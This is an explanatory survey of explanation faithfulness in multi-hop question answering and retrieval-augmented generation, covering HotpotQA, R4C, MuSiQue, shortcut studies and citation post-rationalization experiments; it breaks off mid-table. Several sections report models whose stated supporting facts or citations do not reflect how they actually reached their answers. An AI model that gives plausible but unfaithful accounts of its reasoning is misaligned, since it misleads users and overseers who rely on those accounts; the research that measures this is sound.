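# Introspective and justification explanations in question answering, and whether they reflect the model's reasoning

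## Two kinds of explanation for an answer

Question answering programs take a question in ordinary language and return an answer. In reading comprehension, a common form of the task, the program also receives passages of text to search. Many question answering programs return an explanation with the answer, and researchers distinguish two kinds. A justification explanation lists evidence that supports the answer, while an introspective explanation describes how the program reached it. The two can differ because a program may present good evidence that it did not use to find the answer.

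Multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining two or more facts, illustrate the difference. An example is "Which record company released the song Barracuda?" According to one passage, the song is on the album Little Queen, and according to another, Portrait Records released that album. The question never mentions the album, which researchers call the bridge entity because it joins the two facts. The first version of *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) uses this question to compare two explanations of the answer. The first is the set of supporting sentences, numbered s2 and s4. The second is a derivation, which writes out the steps that lead from the facts to the answer.

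| Supporting sentences | Derivation |
|---|---|
| s2, which links the song to the album | Step 1: Barracuda is on the album Little Queen |
| s4, which links the album to the company | Step 2: Little Queen was released by Portrait Records |

A supporting sentence usually contains more than the argument needs, so the reader has to pick out the relevant part. In another example, about the record company behind an album called BYO Split Series Volume II, the supporting sentence also names the two bands on the record. The crowdworker who wrote the derivation left out the bands and kept only the fact that the album belongs to the BYO Split Series. A derivation is therefore more explicit than a list of sentences. This does not show that it describes the program that gave the answer any more accurately, since neither column of the table contains information about the program.

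Most question-answering programs today are language models, neural networks that predict the next word of a text. The network cuts the text into words or pieces of words and replaces each piece with a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each position from the old one and the vectors at other positions. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state. The network uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary. The program uses these scores to choose a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. "The computation behind the answer" means all the hidden states and arithmetic from the question to the words "Portrait Records", none of which is labelled as a reasoning step.

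Several computations could produce the answer "Portrait Records". The hidden states might first represent Little Queen and then the company that released it. The training text might have mentioned Barracuda and Portrait Records together so often that the network links them directly, without using the album. Or the network might pick out the only record company in the passages. This last possibility is plausible because Inoue and colleagues cite studies in which reading comprehension systems found answers just by looking for an entity of the right type, such as a person when the question began with "who". The two-step derivation is correct in all three cases, but it describes the model's computation only in the first.

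### Where the distinction comes from

Expert systems of the late twentieth century drew conclusions by chaining hand-written rules. By following the chain, a user could both see how the system had reached its conclusion and judge whether the conclusion was sound. Biran and McKeown (2017) argue in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* that one explanation can no longer serve both purposes when the system uses machine learning. They say that a subject expert who knows nothing of machine learning will not understand a learned model even when its workings are shown in full, so an account of those workings does not justify the prediction to that user. Their earlier workshop paper, *Justification Narratives for Individual Classifications* (2014), proposed telling the user about the evidence that led to the prediction and leaving out how the model works.

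Biran and McKeown still required that the evidence had led to the prediction, and their method took it from the model's own calculations. They worked with linear classifiers, which choose a category by multiplying each feature of the input by a learned weight and adding up the results. A feature's effect is its weight times its value in the current case. Its importance is the same weight times the feature's average value among past members of the category. If a feature has a weight of 2, a value of 3 and a usual average of 0.1, its effect is 6 and its importance is only 0.2. It strongly supports the category but doesn't usually do so, and Biran and McKeown call it "exceptional evidence". If the value and the average were swapped, the feature would be "missing evidence", because it normally supports the category but hardly did this time. Templates then turn these labels into sentences. For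 a more complex model, such as a neural network, they propose applying the method to a linear approximation of the model's behaviour near the current case, so the accuracy of the sentences depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

Biran also surveyed the field with Cotton in *Explanation and Justification in Machine Learning* (2017), which some later authors cite for the two terms. The *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019), a survey from the US defence research agency's explainable-AI programme, quotes Biran and Cotton's forecast that justifying the decisions of AI systems "will only become more crucial".

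*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), a computer vision paper, words the distinction most clearly. It presents a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence of explanation. The paper defines an introspection explanation as one that describes how the model determines its output, such as "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". (A filter is a small pattern detector inside an image network, and its activation is the strength of its response.) A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, such as "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". The system produces justifications because a person who has never heard of filters can still look for red eyes. The paper cites Biran and McKeown (2014), who chose justifications for much the same reason.

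Hendricks and colleagues used one network to classify the bird and a second to write a sentence from image features and the predicted species. To make the sentences specific, they rewarded the second network when a third could recover the correct species from the sentence alone. No part of this training rewarded agreement with whatever the classifier had relied on. The people who wrote the example sentences were describing the birds, not explaining a classification. The researchers also tried giving the second network a wrong species. Given the label "painted bunting" and a photograph of a cliff swallow, it described a small bird with a red belly and a blue head, colours absent from the photograph. Given the same label and a photograph of an oriole, it described colours closer to the oriole's real ones, so the image still had some influence. But because the sentence can follow the label even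 when the photograph contradicts it, it is poor evidence of how the classifier chose the label.

*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) applies the distinction to questions about images. When asked what a person in a photograph is doing, the model answers "Skiing". A justification would be that the person is on a snowy hill wearing skis, while an introspective explanation would be that the model focused on a particular region of the photograph when choosing its answer. To give both kinds of explanation, the model produces a sentence and two attention maps, which record how much weight the network gives to each region of the image. One map comes from the step that chooses the answer and the other from the step that writes the sentence.

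With both maps, Park and colleagues could make a comparison that was not possible with the bird system. On a second task, naming the activity in a photograph, they asked people to mark the regions that justified the correct label, then correlated the maps with those marks (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The map from the sentence-writing step scored 0.37, and the map from the answering step scored 0.04. On visual questions the gap was much smaller, 0.31 against 0.23. For activities at least, the model seems to have based its sentences on the evidence a person would cite and its answers on something else. Park and colleagues state that the text may not reflect the model's decision process, and that human explanations do not always match the original reasoning either.

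Two years later, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Commonsense Justification for Action Explanation*, stated the distinction in a single sentence, citing both Park and colleagues and Biran and McKeown. Introspective explanation "addresses the process of decision making", while justification explanation "gathers evidence to support a certain decision". This short version was enough for their own work, which dealt only with justification, such as picking out "the meat is sliced" as a reason to label an image with the verb "chop". However, it left out the filters and the regions, so its description of how a decision is made could refer to a person's decision as well as a network's.

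### How the meaning shifted

Inoue and colleagues applied this definition to reading comprehension in 2019 and used the room it left for interpretation. They classed the supporting sentences in HotpotQA, a large collection of multi-hop questions, as justification explanations, and their own derivations as introspective ones. In a table of earlier collections, they also marked e-SNLI and CoS-E as introspective. Both contain free-text explanations, written by people, of why an answer is right. In e-SNLI the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in CoS-E it is to answer commonsense questions.

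None of this is introspection by the standard of Hendricks and colleagues, because the people who wrote the explanations had no access to any model, and for most of the questions there was no particular model to explain. Inoue and colleagues asked their crowdworkers, "What is your reasoning in your mind?" The crowdworkers may well have introspected honestly, but they were describing their own reasoning. Park and colleagues had noted that research on introspective explanations needs only data and the model, whereas justification systems need human examples for comparison. Under the new usage, introspective explanations needed human examples too.

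The motive for the shift was reasonable. Inoue and colleagues worried about systems that reach right answers through shortcuts, which are harder to conceal when a system must write out every step. They wanted each system to output "its introspective explanations", and the human derivations would serve as reference explanations for scoring them. But a match with the reference shows only that the system can produce the steps a person would write.

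The published version of the paper, which appeared in 2020 and named the task *R4C*, dropped the word "introspective". It calls derivations "explanations that justify predicted answers", which makes them justification explanations under the earlier distinction. It still presents the task as a way to evaluate a system's "internal reasoning", but its score measures how closely the system's steps resemble, in entities and relations, the best match among three human derivations. A model could get full marks if it had memorised the link between Barracuda and Portrait Records and had separately learned to write two-step derivations.

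The earlier usage remained in use after its removal. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, credit the 2020 paper, which Stenetorp also co-wrote, with the distinction between justification and introspective explanation. They define an introspective explanation as the derivation of the answer, and recommend that tests of reading comprehension ask for such explanations as a way to inspect internal reasoning. They mention only briefly that one must take the explanations' faithfulness into account, although this is an important condition.

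Storks, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Best of Both Worlds*, returned to the older sense, citing Biran and Cotton. An introspective explanation describes how a decision is made, while a justification explanation gathers evidence for it, and they work on the second kind. Their example is a school science question, "What can people harness the differential heating of air for?" The answer is electricity production, and the explanation has two links: differential heating of air produces wind, and wind is used for producing electricity. This has the same structure as the Barracuda derivation, with wind in place of Little Queen, and Inoue and colleagues (2019) would have called it introspective. Storks and colleagues call it a justification. Their system receives the question and the correct answer, then searches some 17 million facts for a pair that connects them, so the resulting chain cannot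 be a record of how anyone arrived at the answer.

### Form and truth about the model

The disagreement over labels comes from conflating an explanation's form, which can be a list of evidence or a derivation, with whether it accurately describes the model that gave the answer. All four combinations of form and accuracy occur.

| | True of the model | Not shown to be true of the model |
|---|---|---|
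| **List of evidence** | Biran and McKeown: the features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction, computed from its weights | Hendricks and colleagues: "because it has red eyes", written by a second network |
| **Derivation** | Inoue and colleagues: the path that a shortest-path program followed to its answer | A crowdworker's two steps for Barracuda, placed beside a language model's answer |

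The shortest-path program in the lower left cell was a simple system that Inoue and colleagues built for comparison in 2019. It turns the passages into a graph, with entities as points and the phrases that connect them as links. It then picks the candidate answer the fewest links away from the entity in the question, and prints the links it crossed as its derivation. The derivation is accurate because it is the path the program used to choose its answer. The program answered questions poorly, with an answer precision of 3.6 percent against 45 percent for the researchers' main model. An explanation can therefore accurately describe a program that works badly, and anyone who wants to catch bad reasoning needs such explanations.

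The case in the lower right cell causes the most confusion. A derivation can be correct without describing how a model reached its answer. The crowdworker's two steps for Barracuda, for example, would be just as correct if no computer had ever answered the question. But because the steps of a derivation are ordered and each leads to the next, readers naturally take it as a report of what happened inside the model. They are less likely to read a list of sentences this way.

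### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two terms that avoid the dispute over "introspective". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Either can occur without the other. As an example of plausibility alone, they describe a separate text generator that learns from human explanations and comments on a model's decisions after the fact. The bird system did something similar.

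The opposite case is rarer in print because researchers seldom publish explanations that read badly, but the 2019 paper by Inoue and colleagues contains one. Their main model had to connect the single "Bumped" with the single "Hands Up", and it gave a comma as the relation between them. The comma came from a list of singles in one of the passages. The human derivation linked the two singles through the album Sex and Travel. Inoue and colleagues grant that the comma was a useful clue for predicting the answer, but they count the step as an error because no human reader could make sense of it. The step probably described the model's reasoning more accurately than the human derivation did.

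Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A more convincing explanation can do more harm. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another hypothetical case, a program highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights show what the program relied on.

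From this they conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality or human-written reference explanations, because both measure what people think the model ought to have done. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. This holds well enough for a large language model, whose hidden states nobody can simply read, but not for every system, since anyone who reads the rules of the shortest-path program can check its derivations against them. The argument is a direct objection to scoring a system's "internal reasoning" by its resemblance to human derivations, as *R4C* does. They are equally wary of models whose builders call them interpretable by design. Attention maps like those of Park and colleagues were considered interpretable in this way until several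 studies cast doubt on it.

A definition in terms of "the true reasoning process" leaves open what such a process is and how to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard answer in the literature, but they did find three assumptions underneath the existing tests, which they set out without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. An explanation method then fails if it explains two such models differently.
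- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. A method then fails if its explanations change while the inputs and answers stay nearly the same.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. One can then delete the parts that an explanation marks as important and see whether the answer changes.

Multi-hop questions raise some problems for all three assumptions. A model that goes through Little Queen and a model that has memorised the record company give the same answer about Barracuda, so the first assumption separates them only if they disagree on some other question. A slight rewording might switch a single model from one route to the other without changing its answer, which would contradict the second assumption. The third assumption requires the two supporting sentences to contribute independently,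 but each is nearly useless without the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and a close enough search will always find an input on which the omission matters. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Even the shortest-path program would fail an all-or-nothing test, because when several candidates are equally close to the entity in the question, it picks one at random, and the derivation it prints leaves out the random choice.

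## Selecting the supporting facts

The simplest justification explanation is a list of sentences picked from the text. Much of the research on such lists uses HotpotQA, the collection of multi-hop questions whose supporting sentences Inoue and colleagues compared with their own derivations. Most earlier collections gave systems only the right answer to learn from. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) added the sentences that lead to the answer, so that systems could learn to find them and show them to users.

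### Building HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues started from the hyperlinks in Wikipedia. When the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the linked entity can often serve as a bridge between the two opening paragraphs. They kept only links to hand-picked categories of article, because entities such as countries or internet protocols seldom led to sensible questions. A crowdworker read each pair of paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, gave the answer and marked the sentences needed to reach it. In about a quarter of the tasks, the worker instead wrote a question comparing two entities from the same list, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" In total, they collected 112,779 questions.

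One question asks for a musician's previous band and identifies the musician only as the member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the worker marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs as supporting facts.

A system that received only these two paragraphs would have little to search. Yang and colleagues therefore added eight distractors, Wikipedia paragraphs that share distinctive words and word pairs with the question, and shuffled all ten. In a harder version, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles. For the test sets, the researchers kept only questions that their own model had failed to answer with confidence. They also checked 100 questions by hand and judged that about 6 percent could be answered from just one of the two paragraphs, but later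 work contradicted this estimate.

### Scoring answers and sentences

HotpotQA has two kinds of score. Exact match is 1 if the system's output is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (P), the share of the output that is correct, with recall (R), the share of the reference that the output contains:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For answers the units are words, and for supporting facts they are sentences. The joint score multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls, then applies the same formula:

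P(joint) = P(answer) × P(sentences)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(sentences)

Suppose a system answers the Barracuda question with "Portrait" instead of "Portrait Records", and selects s2, s4 and one sentence that the reference leaves out.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Sentences | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| Joint | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.57 |

All three exact-match scores are 0. Researchers average each score over the questions and usually report it out of 100. The first model that Yang and colleagues tested had these F1 scores:

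| Text to search | Answer | Supporting facts | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs | 58.99 | 66.62 | 41.37 |
| All of Wikipedia | 34.40 | 40.69 | 17.85 |

The model got both the answer and the supporting sentences exactly right on only 12.04 percent of questions when given ten paragraphs, and on 2.63 percent when given all of Wikipedia. On a sample of 1,000 questions, crowdworkers reached 91.40 F1 for answers and 82.55 for answers and supporting sentences together. But even when the researchers compared each worker with the closest match among at least three others, both the answer and the sentences matched exactly only 52.3 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing supporting facts is more subjective than answering.

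### A typical model

Many later systems resembled this first model. Its lower layers compute a vector for each word in the paragraphs, using the question and the surrounding text.

The model then predicts the supporting facts and the answer. For each sentence, it joins the vectors at the first and last words and passes them to a classifier that estimates the probability that the sentence is a supporting fact. Other layers score each word as a possible start or end of the answer, and another classifier predicts whether the answer is "yes", "no" or a stretch of text. Training reduces the errors on both tasks at once.

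The answer and the selected sentences both depend on the network's lower layers, but the model can compute them in parallel. In the Barracuda example, one part of the network can select s2 and s4 while another marks "Portrait Records" as the answer. This design doesn't ensure that the answer comes from the selected sentences, or that the selection reflects how the model found the answer.

Training on supporting facts raised answer F1 slightly, from 56.19 to 58.28. When Yang and colleagues gave the model only the sentences marked as supporting facts, F1 reached 66.98. Learning to select those sentences therefore brought only a small part of the benefit of being given them.

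### Answers from a single paragraph

If a question needs two paragraphs, a model that reads them one at a time should fail. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built such a model from the language model BERT. It read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and scored how likely each paragraph was to contain no answer. It then took its final answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model reached 67.08 F1, while the best published system at the time reached 69.76.

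People could also often answer without one of the supporting paragraphs. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two paragraphs the question was about. The researchers then examined 100 bridge questions and found that only 27 required two hops. Another 35 had distractor paragraphs too weak to make the second hop necessary. One of these asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held a government position. In 26 more, part of the question was enough to identify the answer. Another 8 were ordinary single-hop questions, and the remaining 4 had faulty answers.

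For many questions, the supporting facts therefore include sentences that a careful reader does not need to answer them. But the single-paragraph model did little better than chance on comparison questions where the answer clearly depended on both entities.

Min and colleagues tried better distractors as a remedy, choosing paragraphs that their model mistook for ones with the answer. The model's score dropped to 46.84, then rose to 60.10 after they retrained it with distractors of this kind.

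Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing any other. They counted a question as solved if the top-scoring sentence contained the answer. The model solved 57.2 percent of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4 percent for a random choice. The test is somewhat lenient, since a sentence may contain several plausible answers. One question asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The bridge entity is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence with the answer, "Delhi", repeats so many of the question's words that a model can find it without first identifying the company.

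In WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset, systems choose from a list of possible answers. A model given only the question and the list chose correctly 59.7 percent of the time, close to the accuracy of several published systems that also used the text.

### Do ordinary models take the shortcuts?

Min and colleagues and Chen and Durrett used models designed to be unable to combine facts. These models showed that shortcuts existed, but a model given the full text might still reason as intended. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested this by adding decoys. They copied the paragraph containing the answer, then changed both the answer and the bridge entity in the copy. For Barracuda, a decoy might name a different company as the publisher of a different album. The original answer is still correct, but a model that only looks for a record company now finds several.

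A standard model's exact match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67 with four decoys for each paragraph that contained the answer. In 96.3 percent of the questions it newly got wrong, its answer overlapped a decoy. A version also trained to select supporting facts fell less, from 43.12 to 34.00, so learning to select evidence apparently made this model's answers depend more on the evidence. But the same training slightly lowered the score on decoys of a second model, designed to take two steps, from 34.71 to 32.30.

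To get the intermediate answers directly, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...*, split each of 1,000 bridge questions into two sub-questions. They checked the sub-questions by hand and put them to three leading systems. One system correctly answered "1999" when asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. When asked for the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

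The three systems failed at least one sub-question for 49.8 to 60.4 percent of the questions they answered correctly. The range falls to about 38 to 49 percent if answers that differ slightly in wording are also accepted. Some of these failures probably came from the unfamiliar wording of the sub-questions rather than from shortcuts. The systems sometimes missed the second sub-question, which should be easy for a system that took a shortcut to the last step, because it has the same answer as the full question and also names the bridge entity.

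### Disconnected reasoning

These experiments did not show how much of a model's score came from combining facts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, proposed a way to estimate this for any model. They define disconnected reasoning as reaching the right output by processing parts of the evidence separately and merging the results trivially.

For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the test runs as follows:

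1. Remove the paragraph that links Barracuda to Little Queen and run the model on the rest.
2. Put it back, remove the paragraph that links Little Queen to Portrait Records, and run the model again.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model gave with the higher score. For supporting facts, pool the selections from both runs.

The model never receives the two facts together, so if the merged output is correct, the model did not need to connect them. With more than two supporting facts, the test covers every way of dividing them into two groups, and a correct merged output for any one division is enough to show this.

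XLNet, a newer language model, scored 71.9 answer F1 on HotpotQA. By the test's measure, only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts, about the same as for a much simpler earlier model. Most of the progress between the two models therefore came from better disconnected reasoning.

Trivedi and colleagues also tested how well a model could find supporting facts without connecting them. They trained XLNet on the divided inputs, and it identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of up to 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of up to 75.7. An ordinary XLNet that read all the paragraphs together scored 83.9 on sentences, only about eight points higher. In the Barracuda example, a model can select both supporting sentences without determining that they concern the same album, because one contains the song's name and the other may be the only sentence that identifies which company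 released an album.

Trivedi and colleagues checked the test on a version of XLNet that processes one paragraph at a time. The test correctly attributed nearly all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning. But a model may behave differently with half the evidence than with all of it. The researchers acknowledge that the test also penalizes a model that learned the missing fact in training and connects it to the other one.

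### MuSiQue

The same four researchers then built *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a collection meant to exclude shortcuts from the start. They begin with a calculation that assumes a model answers each single step correctly 80 percent of the time and that success at one step does not affect the next. Such a model will complete a two-step chain 64 percent of the time and a four-step chain 41 percent of the time. If it can guess the last answer without the earlier ones half of the time, it will do better on four-step questions by guessing than by reasoning through the steps, so a good collection has to make such guesses fail.

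They state this as two conditions on a strong trained model. It must fail to answer any step when the answer to an earlier step is missing from the question, and it must fail to answer any step without the passages. To approach these conditions, they worked upwards from single-hop questions in five existing collections:

- They paired questions where the answer to one appears in the other. "Which album is Barracuda on?" would pair with "Which record company released Little Queen?"
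- They blanked out the linking entity and gave models the question "Which record company released ___?" with ten paragraphs. If the models still tended to answer correctly, the pair was out. Only 26.5 percent of second questions survived. They also removed opening questions that models could answer without any passage.
- They joined the remaining pairs into chains of two to four steps, and divided the collection so that the training questions shared no sub-question, intermediate answer or supporting paragraph with the test questions.
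- They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors were themselves supporting paragraphs for other single-hop questions, so a model could not recognise the right ones by their general character.
- Crowdworkers turned each chain into one natural question.

The finished collection has 24,814 questions. A second version adds a copy of each question whose paragraphs lack one of the needed facts, and a system gets credit only if it tells the two apart.

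The precautions worked to a considerable extent. With equal amounts of training data, F1 scores compare as follows:

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by a model limited to one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Answers by disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Supporting paragraphs by disconnected reasoning | 93.0 | 63.4 |

Without the blanking filter, the one-paragraph model would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue. It would have scored 85.1 if the questions had been split randomly into training and test sets, mostly because of overlap between the two sets.

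Some shortcuts remained. A model that answered directly scored about 42 on questions of every length, as one would expect if it were guessing the last step. The best step-by-step model's score fell from 57.9 on two-step questions to 28.1 on four-step ones. The score for finding supporting paragraphs without connecting them dropped by 30 points but was still high, at 63.4.

Designing a dataset to require multi-hop reasoning does not guarantee that it will. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced another dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and concluded that it "ensures multi-hop reasoning". But when Trivedi and colleagues trained a model on its paragraphs without the questions, the model still found the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0. The same kind of model scored 0 on MuSiQue.

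### Current models and remembered answers

These numbers all come from models that are long out of date. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are still the standard tests, and *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) describes MuSiQue as generally considered the hardest of the three. But the main shortcut has changed, because a current model may be able to answer from what it learned in training, without reading the passages.

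*GRASP* (2026), a paper on a system that searches for evidence step by step, calls HotpotQA increasingly "near-solved" and therefore less useful as a test. Google's Gemini did surprisingly well on it without any passages. *GRASP* attributes this to facts Gemini learned in training, since the questions draw on Wikipedia and have circulated widely. Gemini did much worse on MuSiQue without passages.

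That gap supports MuSiQue's design, but its filter becomes less effective over time. The filter removed questions that 2021 models could answer without the passages. Later models can recall far more facts, and the questions have been public for years. Researchers still use them. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) tests models on all 2,417 answerable development questions. As a precaution, it leaves out 22 training questions that match a development question or one of its sub-questions.

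Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is hard to detect in models that write out their reasoning. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes forcing a model to answer immediately. Across benchmarks, models that answer without written reasoning are generally more likely to be right on contaminated questions than on clean ones. A right answer still does not prove contamination, because a strong model may be able to solve the question without writing anything down.

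Some researchers have therefore examined the written reasoning steps instead of the answers. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), people labelled the reasoning errors of six language models on all three collections. An automatic judge meant to extend this work agreed with the human labels only 50 to 75 percent of the time, so checking the steps on a large scale is unreliable.

When a model can answer from memory, the supporting facts it selects are even weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. A model that remembers the record company can select s2 and s4 and score perfectly on both the answer and the supporting facts without having used the passages to answer.

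### What a high supporting-fact score shows

A system with a high score can find the sentences that people marked as relevant. These sentences help a reader check the answer, although the R4C annotations showed that they often contain details the argument does not need. The markings are also an imperfect standard. Trivedi and colleagues found the sentence-level markings too noisy for one of their experiments and used whole paragraphs instead.

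The sentences a system selects may not be the ones it used to reach its answer. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough!*, examined models with separate outputs for the answer and the supporting facts. They found that some explanations left out facts the model had used, and others included facts unrelated to its answer. In one model, 11.55 percent of the answers lay outside the sentences it had selected.

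The joint score does not correct this, because it compares the answer and the selected sentences with the human reference, not with each other. Suppose a system answers "Portrait Records" and selects s2 and an irrelevant sentence. Its joint F1 is 0.5, although the reader never sees the sentence that contains the answer. If the system instead names the wrong company and selects the sentence that led to the error, its joint score is 0, although this explanation would let the reader discover the mistake.

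Schuff and colleagues therefore measured the connection between the selected sentences and the answers without human references, by removing sentences and running the model again. Removing up to four selected sentences changed 77.06 percent of the answers, compared with 16.39 percent for up to four unselected sentences, so the selections were clearly related to the answers. But removing s4 also removes "Portrait Records", so even a model that only looks for a record company would have to change its answer. Removing only s2, which links the song to the album, would be more revealing, because a model that ignores the album could still give the same answer.

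## Citations in generated answers, and whether the cited source was used

The systems built for HotpotQA select supporting sentences with a classifier. Current systems more often write the answer as prose, with bracketed numbers that point to documents. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the question and gives them, numbered, to a language model along with the question.

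The simplest way to get citations is to ask the model for them. *VeriCite* (2025) prompts the model to answer from the passages and to "Cite at least one passage in each sentence". In the running example, the model might write "Barracuda is on Little Queen [1], which Portrait Records released [2]." It produces the citation numbers the same way as the words, by predicting what comes next. Other systems write the answer without citations, then search for documents that support it. Those citations cannot show where the answer came from, because the system wrote the answer before searching.

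In both designs, the citations are justification explanations. A reader can open passage 2 and check that Portrait Records released the album, but, as with supporting facts, the model may have answered from memory.

### Support and use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. If the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that fits, the citation is "post-rationalized". For example, a model that remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a document that states this, making the citation correct but not faithful, or one that only praises Berlin's night-life, making it neither.

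A document can also influence an answer without supporting it, as when a model misreads a passage and writes something false. Someone tracing the error would need to find that passage, but a search for supporting evidence would miss it.

The word "faithful" can mislead readers of this literature. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for example, calls a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, which is only the first of Wallat and colleagues' conditions. Most evaluations measure support, typically with a classifier that judges whether the statement follows from the cited passage. An answer that the model recalled from memory passes this check if the cited passage supports it.

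### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to cite sources in its answers. They gave it questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. Because the phrase alone supports no claim, they treated a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

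When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if the passage was random, 57 percent if the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else. The 57 percent figure measures how often one model cited a passage because a phrase had been planted in it. Wallat and colleagues' summary, which reports a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 percent of citations, is too broad because the experiment did not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

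Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the planted words attracted a citation in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9 percent on a set that used other web pages. The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Counting any citation of the altered passage, the rate was 79 to 90 percent with the planted words and 100 percent without them, because they had chosen only passages that were already cited.

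In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. The article about Ledger was still among the passages, so the model may well have read the answer there and cited the wrong passage. The test therefore shows that matching words can determine a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also grant that the model might have been following the instruction to cite a passage containing its words.

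van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar tendency inside another model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its decision to add a citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same entity, and much less on the hidden state at the answer itself.

Rewarding a model for correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from Qwen2.5-7B. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one dataset. The experiment could have missed an improvement smaller than about seven percentage points.

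### Removing parts of the context

A more direct way to measure use is to remove text and run the model again, as Schuff and colleagues did with supporting facts. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the context, the text given to the model with the question. Each time, they compute how probable the model's original answer still is. Let v record which sentences remain, with vᵢ = 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not:

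f(v) = probability of the original answer, given the question and the remaining sentences

g(v) = ln( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )

g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The second line converts the probability to log-odds, which, like a sum, can take any value. The third line is a linear approximation with a constant b, where the weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. LASSO fits the approximation by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets most weights to zero. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, 32 random removals were enough even for a context of 98 sentences.

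Suppose a model answers "Portrait Records" from three sentences. Sentence s1 is about the band's tour, s2 links the song to the album, and s4 links the album to the company. The probabilities below are invented, and removing s1 does not change them.

| s2 | s4 | Probability of "Portrait Records" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
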